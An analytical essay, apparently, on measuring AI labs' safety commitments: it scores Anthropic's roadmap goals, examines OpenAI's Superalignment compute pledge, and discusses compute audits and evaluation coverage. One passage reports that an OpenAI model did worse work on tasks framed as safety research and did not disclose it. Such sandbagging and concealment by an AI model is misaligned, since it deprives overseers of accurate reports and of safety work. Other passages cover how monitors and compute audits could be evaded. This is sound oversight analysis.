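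## Can a published safety roadmap be tracked like a defence contract?

Among the AI labs' commitments, the goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap come closest to a defence contractor's plan. Several have both a target date and a statement of how confident the company is, and Anthropic archives the old wording when it changes a goal. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publicly grades its own progress towards the goals.

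The roadmap started with eight goals on 19 February 2026. One was to choose and start some ambitious security research projects, and on 2 April Anthropic set separate dates for the two it had chosen. The table tracks all ten goals, using Anthropic's archive and the version of the roadmap it had online in November.

| Goal | First date | Outcome | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Done by 2 April | None |
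| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Finished 29 March | On 5 May, decided against a follow-up goal |
| First phase of a prototype of work under extreme security (set 2 April) | 15 May 2026 | Finished 30 September | Date moved on 5 May; little work on physical controls |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Recorded as fulfilled by 8 July | None |
| Prototype for proving which model produced an output (set 2 April) | 30 September 2026 | Finished 30 September | Renamed |
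| Keep Claude in line with its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired 19 October | One duty reworded on 10 July; testing less extensive than intended |
| Automate red-teaming of safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Finished 6 October 2026 | None |
| Automate investigations of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open | None |
| Record and monitor all critical AI development work | 1 January 2027 | Open | None |
| Improve security across the company | 1 July 2027 | Open | Two areas added on 19 October |

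The original dates are well documented. The blogger thezvi copied six of them into *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* soon after the roadmap came out. All six match the version Anthropic had online in June, and the three goals still open in November had kept their dates. The one error in the June version was a date of 15 September for the first phase of the security prototype. On 29 July, Anthropic corrected this to 30 September. Anyone who had copied the earlier date would have wrongly recorded a 15-day delay.

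### Three ways to score the record

Seven of the ten goals are closed. Anthropic treats six of them as completed or fulfilled and labels the seventh, the alignment goal, "retired", so by its own account it achieved 86% of the closed goals.

A stricter test is whether Anthropic delivered the original scope by the original date. The data retention report, the automated red-teaming and the second security prototype pass. The alignment goal fails because its original scope was not delivered, and the first phase of the extreme-security prototype fails because it was four and a half months late.

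Whether Anthropic met the other two goals on time depends on how one reads the log. Anthropic wrote that it had started the research projects "by" 2 April, one day after the target date, and completed the policy goal "by" 8 July, seven days after the target date. It may have met both goals on time and updated the page later, in which case the strict score is 5 of 7. If the log gives the actual dates, the strict score is 3 of 7.

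Whether the second prototype counts as a kept commitment is also debatable. Anthropic planned a technique for "provably" signing a model's outputs, but now prefers the term "inference verification" because there are several ways to get the same assurance. The prototype does check that outputs come from a particular set of weights, and Anthropic's Frontier Red Team lists a research post on the subject on one of its pages, so it counts as kept here. Treating it as redefined would lower both strict scores by one.

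Weighted milestones allow partial credit. Anthropic publishes no weights, so suppose each goal is worth 1 point, split equally among its parts. Five goals earn full credit. The extreme-security project had roughly three parts: an inventory of what the company would need, trial environments, and physical controls. Anthropic did the first two, which earns 0.67. The alignment goal had five parts.

| Part of the alignment goal | What Anthropic reported | Credit |
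|---|---|---|
| Keep the public constitution up to date | Done | 1 |
| Check a sample of training data against it | Done, then no longer routine | 0.5 |
| Assess models' behaviour against it | Reported for all assessed models | 1 |
| Use interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) in these assessments | Featured in all recent system cards | 1 |
| Thoroughly red-team its own arguments that the models are aligned | Done less extensively than intended | 0.5 |

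That makes 4 out of 5, or 0.8, and brings the total to 6.47 out of 7.

| Scoring method | Score | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted milestones | 6.47 of 7 | 92% |
| Anthropic's own labels | 6 of 7 | 86% |
| First date and original scope, doubtful dates accepted | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| First date and original scope, log dates taken literally | 3 of 7 | 43% |

Milestone scoring does not penalise lateness, and it gives most of the credit for a goal that Anthropic does not claim to have completed. If work earned credit only when finished by its original deadline, the extreme-security prototype would get none and the milestone score would fall to 83%.

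Some of the credit for the alignment goal also goes to work Anthropic was already doing. It wrote in February that its practices were "already fairly similar" to the assessments it was promising. If only the training-data check and the thorough red-teaming count as new work, the goal earns 0.5, or nothing under the 0/100 rule.

Weighting the goals equally also distorts the result, because an internal report counts as much as an automated red-teaming system. Excluding the three goals that ended in a plan, a report or a policy paper leaves four. For these, Anthropic's labels give 3 of 4, milestones give 87%, and the strict method gives 2 of 4, with no doubtful dates. But with so few goals, the 95% confidence interval around the strict method's 50% runs from about 7% to 93%. GovAI hopes other companies will publish roadmaps too, which would increase both the sample size and transparency.

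### One index for the whole roadmap

A defence official would probably want one figure for the whole programme. For the eight February goals, a simple schedule index is the number finished divided by the number due, counting each goal as finished on the date outsiders could see the result.

| Date | Goals due | Goals finished | Schedule index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 8 July | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
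| 2 October | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 19 October | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |

The index fell when the alignment goal came due. It recovered on the day Anthropic retired that goal, because the company announced the same day that it had finished the red-teaming early. Finishing work on preventing misuse early does not make up for unfinished work on alignment, so the goals have to be tracked separately.

The fall in October also came without warning. Before 1 October, the log contained no sign that the alignment goal was in trouble, and the explanation came 18 days late.

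### Did stated confidence predict the outcome?

Anthropic's statements of confidence could in principle have given an earlier warning. Anthropic made six that can be compared with results, and three of those were about parts of the alignment goal.

| Confidence in February | Goal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| High | Start security research projects | Done by 2 April |
| High | Data retention report | Three days early |
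| High | Alignment assessments, apart from interpretability | Red-teaming fell short |
| Moderate | Updating the constitution and checking training data against it | Constitution updated, routine checks stopped |
| Moderate | Interpretability in alignment assessments | Done |
| Moderate | Automated red-teaming | Almost three months early |

Anthropic met two out of three commitments at each confidence level, so high confidence was no better a sign of success than moderate confidence. This comparison depends on counting the red-teaming of alignment arguments as a part that did not rely on interpretability, which Anthropic implies but does not state. The two commitments it met at high confidence were also due within six weeks, so the company could presumably see most of the work ahead.

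The archive gives no confidence level for the extreme-security prototype, whose first phase was the only goal with a postponed date. Confidence levels would be more useful as percentages than as words, especially if Anthropic updated them every month. A drop from 80% to 50% in August would have been an early warning about the alignment goal, whose confidence label was fixed in February.

### Where the roadmap falls short of earned value

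Earned value needs a defined scope, fixed dates, an objective test of completion and honest cost records. The roadmap does best on dates. Anthropic has moved one, but the archive preserves the original, so an outsider can still measure the full delay.

The scope is much looser. The largest open goal is to finish a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. In October, Anthropic expanded the goal to include physical security at data centres and the security of its computing platforms, because it is building more data centres of its own, but kept the same deadline. This makes the goal more ambitious, but it also lowers the measured progress even though nobody has slowed down, as happens when a radar turns out to need extra packages.

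The monitoring goal has no clear test for completion. Its title commits Anthropic only to "moving toward" a state in which it monitors everything in its AI development, and almost any progress would satisfy that. In the policy, Anthropic says it will achieve that state by the time AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, which the roadmap describes as plausible as soon as early 2027. Anyone tracking the goal has to decide in advance which wording to apply on 1 January.

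Of the roadmap's goals, automated red-teaming has the best test of completion, because Anthropic said in February that the system would have to beat its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find ways past the filters that block dangerous requests. Anthropic compared the system with the best human entry on eight bounty questions and three generations of filters. The system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. Even this test does not fully match the goal, because the goal concerned chemical and biological weapons and the comparison used only the biological filters.

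Nobody outside Anthropic can judge whether the data retention report was comprehensive, because it is an internal document. Anthropic counts the policy goal as complete because it considers that a framework it published meets the goal. GovAI describes this as the company "grading its own homework".

Outside reviewers with good access might grade the roadmap differently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used extensive non-public data to check one of Anthropic's risk assessments. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. No comparable review of the roadmap goals appears in Anthropic's log. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators,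 outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They may be able to do such a review.

The biggest gap is cost data. Anthropic publishes neither a budget for each goal nor what it has spent, so nobody outside can calculate a CPI or forecast an overrun. GovAI suggests that the company could commit to minimum staffing or investment for the roadmap. If Anthropic reported against that minimum, outsiders would know the actual cost, but to calculate earned value they would also need the budgeted cost of the finished work. A rough estimate of the staff time each goal should take, published before work starts, would provide that and replace the equal weights used above.

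### Research with an uncertain result

A contractor building a radar usually knows roughly what the steps are, but Anthropic warned in February that automated red-teaming was a research problem and that its progress "may be hard to predict". Under the 0/100 rule, which gives no credit until a task is finished, this goal would have shown no progress on 5 October, with 72% of the time gone, yet the team finished it the next day. Treating research as level of effort, which gives credit as time passes, would have avoided this false alarm, but it would also have hidden any trouble with the alignment goal.

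Intermediate milestones would work better. If Anthropic had run the comparisons one generation of filters at a time, it could have reported 8, 16 and then 24 completed comparisons. A total still at 8 in the summer would have been a useful warning.

Other research is meant to find out whether something is possible at all. A negative result should then earn full credit, because a team credited only for a working system would have a reason to continue a hopeless project. The February version of the security goal allowed for a negative result, since its six-month target was "a working answer to the key open questions".

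Anthropic's view of its prototype changed considerably. When it postponed the first phase in May, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built trial environments and planned to run models in isolated ones soon. The first phase was therefore probably more valuable than it had seemed in May.

Whether the first phase was late also depends on the choice of baseline. Counted from the original start date of 1 April, the six-month target would have run out on 1 October, and the phase finished on 30 September. It counts as late only because Anthropic later published a tighter date. Companies that publish detailed interim dates will record more misses than equally fast companies that give one distant deadline. xAI promised a new framework within three months but gave no interim dates, so outsiders had nothing to check until it was overdue.

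### When is it right to change a goal?

Anthropic says in its policy that it will strive not to make goals less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve them. Outsiders can seldom see the real motive for weakening a goal, but they can ask whether the stated reason would be just as convincing if the work were on schedule.

The decision to stop the routine check of training data, which had found nothing new, passes that test. Anthropic added that a recent re-run again flagged nothing. Finding nothing is a good reason to stop if the check could find problems. Anthropic could show this by planting known conflicts in the data and counting how many the check caught. Without that evidence, a clean result might mean either that the data were fine or that the check was weak.

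Retiring the whole alignment goal is harder to defend. Anthropic said it wanted more time to reflect on which alignment goals would be most effective. But if it had done everything it set out to do, it could have marked the goal complete and then reflected. The decision also left the roadmap with no dated alignment goal, though Anthropic still promises to publish changes to the constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on them.

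Even that promise is looser than the original, though Anthropic describes the new wording as a clarification. Until 10 July, the 90 days ran from "relevant internal updates". If the company changed the constitution and took four months to train and deploy a model on it, the public might now wait about seven months instead of three to read the change.

Moving the prototype's date in May was better management. Anthropic announced the change before the deadline and expected a greater safety benefit from assigning the people to company-wide security improvements instead. The trade may have been a good one, but Anthropic published no figures for how much that work gained, so nobody outside the company can confirm it.

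Anthropic had promised to set a follow-up to its data retention goal within six weeks or announce that it would not. It kept that promise by announcing on 5 May that it would not set one. It said a major project to improve data retention was already under way and that other internal processes would keep it moving. The work may be going well, but there is no longer a public baseline to track it against.

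Anthropic was changing baselines before the roadmap existed. Its first safety framework required evaluations every three months, and in October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that the latest round had been three days late. It said the delay had improved the tests, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Under the new rule, the same evaluations would have been almost three months early, although three days hardly matter and rushed tests could well be worse. Anthropic has also kept changing the policy itself, and its version list shows four revisions between the end of February and early July 2026. A tracker therefore has to note which version applied on which day.

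Because Anthropic can change the roadmap at any time, thezvi considers the whole arrangement a matter of trust, "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". The archive partly addresses this objection, because Anthropic cannot quietly change a date while the old one is still public. It helps less with goals that end when the company decides they have.

Dropping a commitment does not always predict what a company will do. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause nine months earlier.

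### The next deadlines

Two policy goals that Anthropic added in October are due soon. By 15 December 2026 it plans to publish a proposal on how governments can support embedded evaluators, covering their funding, access and independence. By 15 January 2027 it will publish either a proposal on controlling the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to. Either document would meet the January goal, so Anthropic can miss it only by publishing late or not at all.

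Amodei has already outlined possible legislation that includes embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI development, so Anthropic could argue that his essay covers some of the three subjects it listed for December. The company closed its earlier policy goal by pointing to a framework it had published, which shows why outsiders should settle on a test before the deadline. A reasonable test for December is a published proposal that deals with all three subjects.

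## Does the share of computing power given to safety work warn of a miss?

Compute records could supply some of the cost data missing from Anthropic's roadmap, because compute is a large part of the cost of AI research and chip use leaves records. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company describing compute as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and development (R&D).

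A lab's safety compute share is the fraction of its computing power used for safety work. The figure means little unless the reader knows the denominator, which could be all the lab's compute, only its research compute or, as in OpenAI's 2023 pledge, the compute it had secured by a particular date.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI made the pledge on 5 July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment and gave itself four years to work out how to control superintelligence (AI much smarter than people). At the top of its announcement, it dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort. Further down, it said it would dedicate this share "over the next four years".

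The words "to date" limit the pledge to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would not grow with the company. If OpenAI's compute doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be only about 1% of the total by July 2027. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" when it reported the pledge, so its readers could easily have thought OpenAI was promising a fifth of everything it would acquire over the four years. The word "secured" is also unclear, since it could include chips OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

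OpenAI did not promise all this compute to the new team. It called the team its main research bet and expected many others to contribute. But it said the effort was in addition to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT, so it could not fairly count that work towards the 20%.

The timing was the biggest uncertainty. One of Kahn's sources said the team never got a clear explanation of how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. If the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could provide 100 units of compute a year, the team and its partners would get 80 units over four years at 20% a year and 20 units at 5% a year.

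### What the team received

OpenAI's researchers could ask for extra chips, known as "flex" compute, between quarterly budget meetings. According to Kahn's sources, OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and the sources said Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.

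Five sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, with the support of one of the team's leaders. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. If so, the quarterly budgets would probably have shown it by October 2023, about seven months before the team ended, but only to people inside the company.

Kahn did not give a figure for the team's share, but a 2026 New Yorker profile of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz did, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said it got between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. When Jan Leike, who co-led the team, complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because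 the commitment had never been realistic.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. It disputes the researchers' belief that it reserved better chips for profitable work, but the denial that thezvi quotes does not cover the 1% to 2% figure. In May 2024, after both leaders had resigned, OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other parts of the company. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then described an approach to safety that relied more on testing models under development and less on theories about future ones. That could be a sensible reason to spend less on the original plan, though it would not mean OpenAI had kept its pledge.

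Nearly all the evidence comes from anonymous people on or near the team, who had reason to resent the refusals. They also took a risk by talking, because departing employees had signed agreements that let OpenAI take back their equity if they criticised it. The two investigations agree on the main point, but some of the same people may have spoken to both.

### How far behind was OpenAI?

Dividing the share the team received by the share it was due measures the shortfall. This ratio resembles a schedule performance index, but it compares actual with planned computing power, so it doesn't measure how much research the team finished. The table shows the ratio at month ten, when the team ended.

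| Reading of the pledge | Share due in the first year | Share received | Received as a percentage of plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20% | 1% to 2% | 5% to 10% |
| 5% a year | 5% | 1% to 2% | 20% to 40% |
| 1% or 2% a year at first, most of it in year four | 1% to 2% | 1% to 2% | About 100% |

The same facts could describe a team that received almost none of its promised compute or one that was exactly on schedule. Unless a pledge includes a schedule for providing the compute, the share a team has received so far can't warn of a miss.

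The comparison is also uncertain because The New Yorker's figure is a share of "the company's compute", which may mean a later and larger total than the one OpenAI had in July 2023. If the total had doubled since then, the team's 1% to 2% would equal 2% to 4% of the July 2023 amount. The team would then have received 10% to 20% of the planned amount in the first row and 40% to 80% in the second.

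If OpenAI always meant to spend most of the compute in the fourth year, nobody can show before July 2027 that it missed the pledge. It would need to use between 14% and 17% of its 2023 compute on superintelligence alignment in that final year. If its compute has doubled every year since 2023, this is only about 2% of what it has now, so it could conceivably meet the pledge as worded. The commitment still counts as a partial miss here, because the team that was supposed to lead the work got a small fraction of the compute and then disbanded. Murati's reported remark is also better evidence of OpenAI's intentions than any of the ratios.

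OpenAI could have prevented most of this confusion by adding one sentence, such as a promise that alignment research would get at least 5% of the July 2023 capacity in every quarter from January 2024. If it had also published the quarterly figures, outsiders would have seen a ratio between 0.2 and 0.4 by April, a month before the team ended. If the plan had started in October 2023, they would have had a warning in January.

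### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, includes a measurement of the share of compute used for safety work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, safety work used about 6% of the company's AI R&D compute between 13 and 20 July. Because the 6% is a share of research compute, it can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 20%.

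Anthropic also published a figure of 12%, but accounts differ on what it measures. EconoTimes reports that AI-driven R&D used 12% of all AI R&D compute, in which case the figure doesn't measure safety work. A summary on the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), gives 12% as safety's share of the compute used in AI-led R&D, which would be twice its share overall.

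A share measured over a single week is an unreliable indicator. If a large training run doubled the rest of Anthropic's research compute for a week, the safety share would fall from 6% to about 3% without any change in safety work. There was also no published plan to compare the July figure with, so it could have been below, above or equal to what the company intended.

The roadmap provides a small test of whether this figure can warn of a miss. After the July week, Anthropic missed its alignment goal but finished automated red-teaming early, so the same 6% figure could not have shown which goal was at risk. Separate compute figures for each goal might have, especially if Anthropic had also published how much compute it expected each goal to need.

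The other measurements concern AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an index of how much of Anthropic's AI research Claude does. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its records and sorted them into categories. A separate Claude model then rated how far AI had automated them. By August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervised.

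Anthropic also reported that monitors covered 100% of its agents' actions in August, according to PyTorchKR. IT之家 adds that real-time monitors blocked about one action in 47,000, and that other monitors flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, of which people reviewed the 50 most serious.

The monitoring figures may be more useful than the compute share for tracking the roadmap's monitoring goal. But coverage only shows how much is monitored. A monitor can check every action and still fail to recognise the harmful ones, which is why PyTorchKR lists the detection rate for known misbehaviour among the things outsiders would need to know.

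PyTorchKR lists two requirements for the compute share. Anthropic would have to publish its category definitions with the figures, and someone else would have to rerun Anthropic's classifier on a random sample of the work.

### How an audit of compute would work

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposed a fuller system. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) suggests that companies regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors check the reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) works out the details. Its main aim is to slow AI development by limiting the compute companies use to make models more capable, but the same records would show how much goes to safety research.

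The company first logs every job that runs on its chips, with its chip-hours and chip type. For a research job, it also logs the owner, the code, the data and any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. For a customer's request, it logs the account, the model and the amount of text.

The company then converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100, so that an hour on an old chip doesn't count as much as an hour on a new one. This would have helped the Superalignment team. Next, AI systems and people sort the research jobs into those that make models more capable and those that do not. The company also estimates how much of its compute sat idle.

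The company would then publish the overall split, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, its conversion rates between chips and an estimate of its error rate. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects from the non-capabilities category. Dean and Larsen propose putting these reports first in the safety framework that California requires, and later in financial statements or another channel where a false figure brings real liability.

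Finally, an outside auditor checks the report. Lifland divides this job into confirming that the compute the auditor can see follows the claimed split and confirming that the company has no hidden compute elsewhere. A lab could pass the first check and fail the second by running some of its research on chips it rents through another firm.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the system with an imaginary company that uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 4% for other research, with another 4% for safeguard classifiers, the programs that check for misuse. If all the non-capabilities research is safety research, the company could truthfully report several different shares:

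- 4% of all its compute goes to safety research;
- 6% of its research compute does, because 4 / (4 + 64) is about 0.06;
- 8% of all its compute goes to safety, if it counts the classifiers as well.

OpenAI's figure of about 20% for the overhead of safety monitoring is the compute that monitors use as a share of the compute used by the work they check. If that work took 20% of a company's compute, monitoring it would take 4% of the total. The figure is therefore not evidence that OpenAI met its 20% commitment.

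A lab's safety share can also rise because the lab uses less compute for research overall. The blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) shows the imaginary company after a slowdown, when it uses 19% of its compute for capabilities research and 11% for other research. Non-capabilities research then gets less than three times as much compute as before, but its share of research compute rises from 6% to 37%. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift too if labs coordinate a slowdown. To avoid confusion, a lab would have to publish the amount of safety compute as well as the share.

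### Could the audit's error hide the safety share?

Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not stand up to companies with a strong incentive to cheat. They argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under heavy pressure. Their summary of this estimate does not give a denominator, which makes a large difference when the safety share is so small. For the imaginary company, which reports that 4% of its compute goes to safety research, the possibilities are:

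| If the 6% is a percentage of | Error, in percentage points of all compute | Range for the true safety share |
|---|---|---|
| The reported safety share | 0.2 | 3.8% to 4.2% |
| Compute for capabilities research | 3.8 | 0.2% to 7.8% |
| All compute | 6 | 0% to 10% |

In the last two rows, the error is about as large as the safety share or larger, so an auditor could not rule out that the company was doing almost no safety research. The same error would matter less for the proposal's main purpose. Larsen and Dean suggest a cap of 15% on capabilities research. If an auditor measured 15% and was off by 6 points, the true figure would be at most 21%, still far below the 64% in the example.

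The random sample of projects offers a better check on the safety share. Because the company would choose projects in proportion to their compute, each of the 30 represents an equal part of the category. If an auditor found all 30 genuine, they could be roughly 95% confident that no more than a tenth of the category was mislabelled. For a company reporting a 4% safety share, that is an error of at most 0.4 percentage points. But if 3 of the 30 were capabilities research, the 95% confidence interval for the mislabelled part would run from about 2% to 27% of the category. The auditor could narrow this interval by combining several reports.

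The sample works only if the auditor can inspect the code and results behind each project, because the company's own description could make almost any project sound like safety research. Sampling only the projects labelled as safety also can't detect safety work filed under capabilities, though a lab trying to show it kept a safety pledge has no reason to hide such work.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how such inspections might go. METR had extensive access and could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

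This arrangement could be good enough for a compute share, because an auditor could confirm a single percentage without publishing the projects behind it. Outsiders would have to trust the auditor's judgement about borderline cases, but not the company's. Anthropic plans to let embedded evaluators from several organisations monitor the measurements it published in September, which could provide the first outside check of the 6% figure.

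Larsen and Dean say they are "not very confident in any given detail" of their plan, which they published quickly because they consider the matter urgent. The 6% error is a projection and was not measured in a real audit.

### What counts as safety work?

Much AI research makes models both safer and more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, is an alignment technique that also makes chatbots far more useful to paying customers. Dean and Larsen would put any work that improves capabilities in the capabilities category, even if it also improves safety. They admit that the boundary is hard to define but argue that this matters little as long as companies can't use the other category to make models much more capable.

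Dean and Larsen's rule suits a slowdown, because it stops a company from evading a cap by labelling its research as safety work, but it suits a pledge to support safety much less well. OpenAI planned to spend much of its promised compute on a system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run many copies of it. Training such a system would probably count as capabilities research under the rule.

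| Work | Under OpenAI's 2023 pledge | Under Dean and Larsen's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training an automated alignment researcher | Counts towards the 20% | Probably capabilities research |
| Training misaligned models on purpose, to see whether tests detect them | Counts towards the 20% | Probably non-capabilities research |
| Checking customers' requests for misuse | Does not count, because it is part of existing safety work | Safeguard classifiers, a separate category |

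So OpenAI could have given the full 20% to the plan it announced and still have scored close to zero on most of it.

A loose definition creates the opposite problem. Suppose a lab spends 6% of its research compute on safety and 94% on everything else. If it relabels one-twentieth of the other work as safety research, the share nearly doubles to 10.7%, even though nobody's work has changed. This resembles a contractor adopting a new baseline. For early warning, keeping the same definition matters more than picking the best one. If a lab changes its definition, it should recalculate the old figures so that outsiders can still see the trend.

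### Does more compute bring more safety?

Even an accurate share measures only an input to safety work. According to IT之家, Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the share does not represent the company's whole safety effort. A lab with many safety researchers who mostly read model outputs and write tests might have a low share and still do good work.

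The Superalignment team's experience is some evidence that a shortage of compute holds research back. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage prevented the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas, and Leike wrote when he resigned that it had made crucial research harder and harder to do. Neither account shows what the team would have discovered with more compute. In December 2023 the team still published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, so 1% to 2% of the company's compute was enough for some results.

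A later experiment at Anthropic needed very little compute. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company gave nine AI agents an open-ended safety research problem in April 2026. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings in a common forum. They worked for 800 hours in total, used about $18,000 of compute and closed 97% of the performance gap the project targeted. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in a week.

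The New Yorker suggested that OpenAI's pledge might have been worth more than a billion dollars, which would pay for over 50,000 experiments at $18,000 each. A lab would probably run out of well-defined problems, or of people able to check the answers, long before it ran out of money. The agents also had a clear score to improve, whereas research on whether a model would behave well in untested situations is much harder to score.

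Cheap experiments could make a safety team's share of compute more important. When people do the research, a team with few chips can still make progress by thinking and writing, but when agents do it, the team's compute also determines how much labour it has. If Claude leads a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and that proportion keeps rising, a team that gets 6% of the compute may end up with little more than 6% of the labour.

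The quality of that labour may also depend on the task. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models did worse work on tasks framed as safety research than on matched tasks framed as capabilities research, and that the model did not disclose this. If a model did a third less useful work on safety tasks, a 6% share of compute would achieve what 4% should, and an auditor who checked only chip-hours would miss the shortfall. A lab could test for this by regularly giving its models matched tasks under both framings, and could publish the difference in quality alongside its compute share.

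## Does the coverage of safety evaluations warn of a miss?

Labs publish much more about their safety tests than about their compute, and safety frameworks usually specify when tests are due. So an outsider can try to count how many of the required tests a lab has finished on time.

Evaluation coverage is the fraction of required safety tests that a lab finished on time. The first step in calculating it is to list every model, risk area and checkpoint for which the lab's framework requires a test. A checkpoint is a stage in a model's life, such as just before its release.

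### Counting the tests

Suppose a framework covers four risk areas: biological weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and loss of control. The lab must test each model in each area twice, once before its own staff start using the model widely and again before the public can use it. With three new models, that makes 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 tests. The table shows how many the lab finished on time.

| Model | Before internal use | Before release | Both |
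|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 8 of 8 |
| B | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 7 of 8 |
| C | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| All | 7 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 18 of 24 |

coverage = 18 / 24 = 75%

An outsider who saw only the results published at release would calculate coverage as 11 / 12, or 92%, and would not know that staff had started using model C before anyone finished testing it.

The 75% also gives full credit for tests that are too easy. A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer tell them apart. If 6 of the 18 finished tests were saturated:

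informative coverage = (18 − 6) / 24 = 50%

Easy tests still have some use, because a model that fails one probably lacks the ability in question, but a pass doesn't show how much further the model's ability goes. A lab could publish the saturated share separately, which here is 6 of 18. That share tends to rise as models improve, even if the lab tests as diligently as before.

Coverage depends heavily on what goes on the list. If the lab decides that model C is only a minor update of model B and needs no tests of its own, coverage rises to 15 of 16, or 94%, although nobody has run another test. A lab can also remove a type of test from its framework. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for doing this in April 2025, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry. OpenAI's updated framework dropped a promise to test versions of its models that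 it had trained further to perform better in risky fields such as bioengineering. Dropping a test has the same effect as rebaselining a defence contract, so a tracker should keep the old list and calculate coverage against both the old and new lists.

A skipped test is also sometimes the miss itself. If a lab has promised to test a model before release and releases it untested, the coverage figure only records that miss. A gap in coverage can be an early warning only if it comes before another commitment falls due. For instance, Model C's four missing tests at the first checkpoint might have been a warning about its release, because the same team probably had to do both rounds of testing.

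### Days available for testing

Testing time can give an earlier warning than coverage, because a lab knows how many days its testers will have as soon as it sets a release date. Suppose a model needs four five-day tests before release and the staff can run two at once, so testing takes ten days. If the lab gives them six days, they will finish only two tests, and anyone who knows the schedule can predict 50% coverage before testing starts.

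In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter and also reported that testers had fewer resources, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds that evaluators sometimes got less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the company's safety practices were still "really rigorous" and suggested that descriptions of reduced testing were not very fair.

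Eight sources make it likely that testers did have much less time. But a shorter period doesn't prove that a lab skipped anything, because automated tests can replace slow manual ones. Outsiders usually can't judge whether a few days were enough, because labs don't routinely publish how long the required tests take.

A little evidence comes from later in 2025, when the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked companies for the longest continuous period they had given an outside evaluator to test a model before release. One company answered more than three weeks and another more than two. Those periods are better than a few days, but they are the longest each company reported, so other evaluators may have had much less time.

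### Late and missing reports

The delay between a model's release and the publication of its test results is the easiest of these measures to collect because both dates are public. OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks before publishing its safety report, which called the product a frontier model. In April 2025, OpenAI again decided for itself which models needed a safety report. It released GPT-4.1 without one, saying none was needed because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

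By mid-April 2025, Google had still not published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, although people were already using the model and many considered it the best on the market. Obsolete cites a Fortune article which found that this violated commitments Google had made to the White House and at the Seoul summit.

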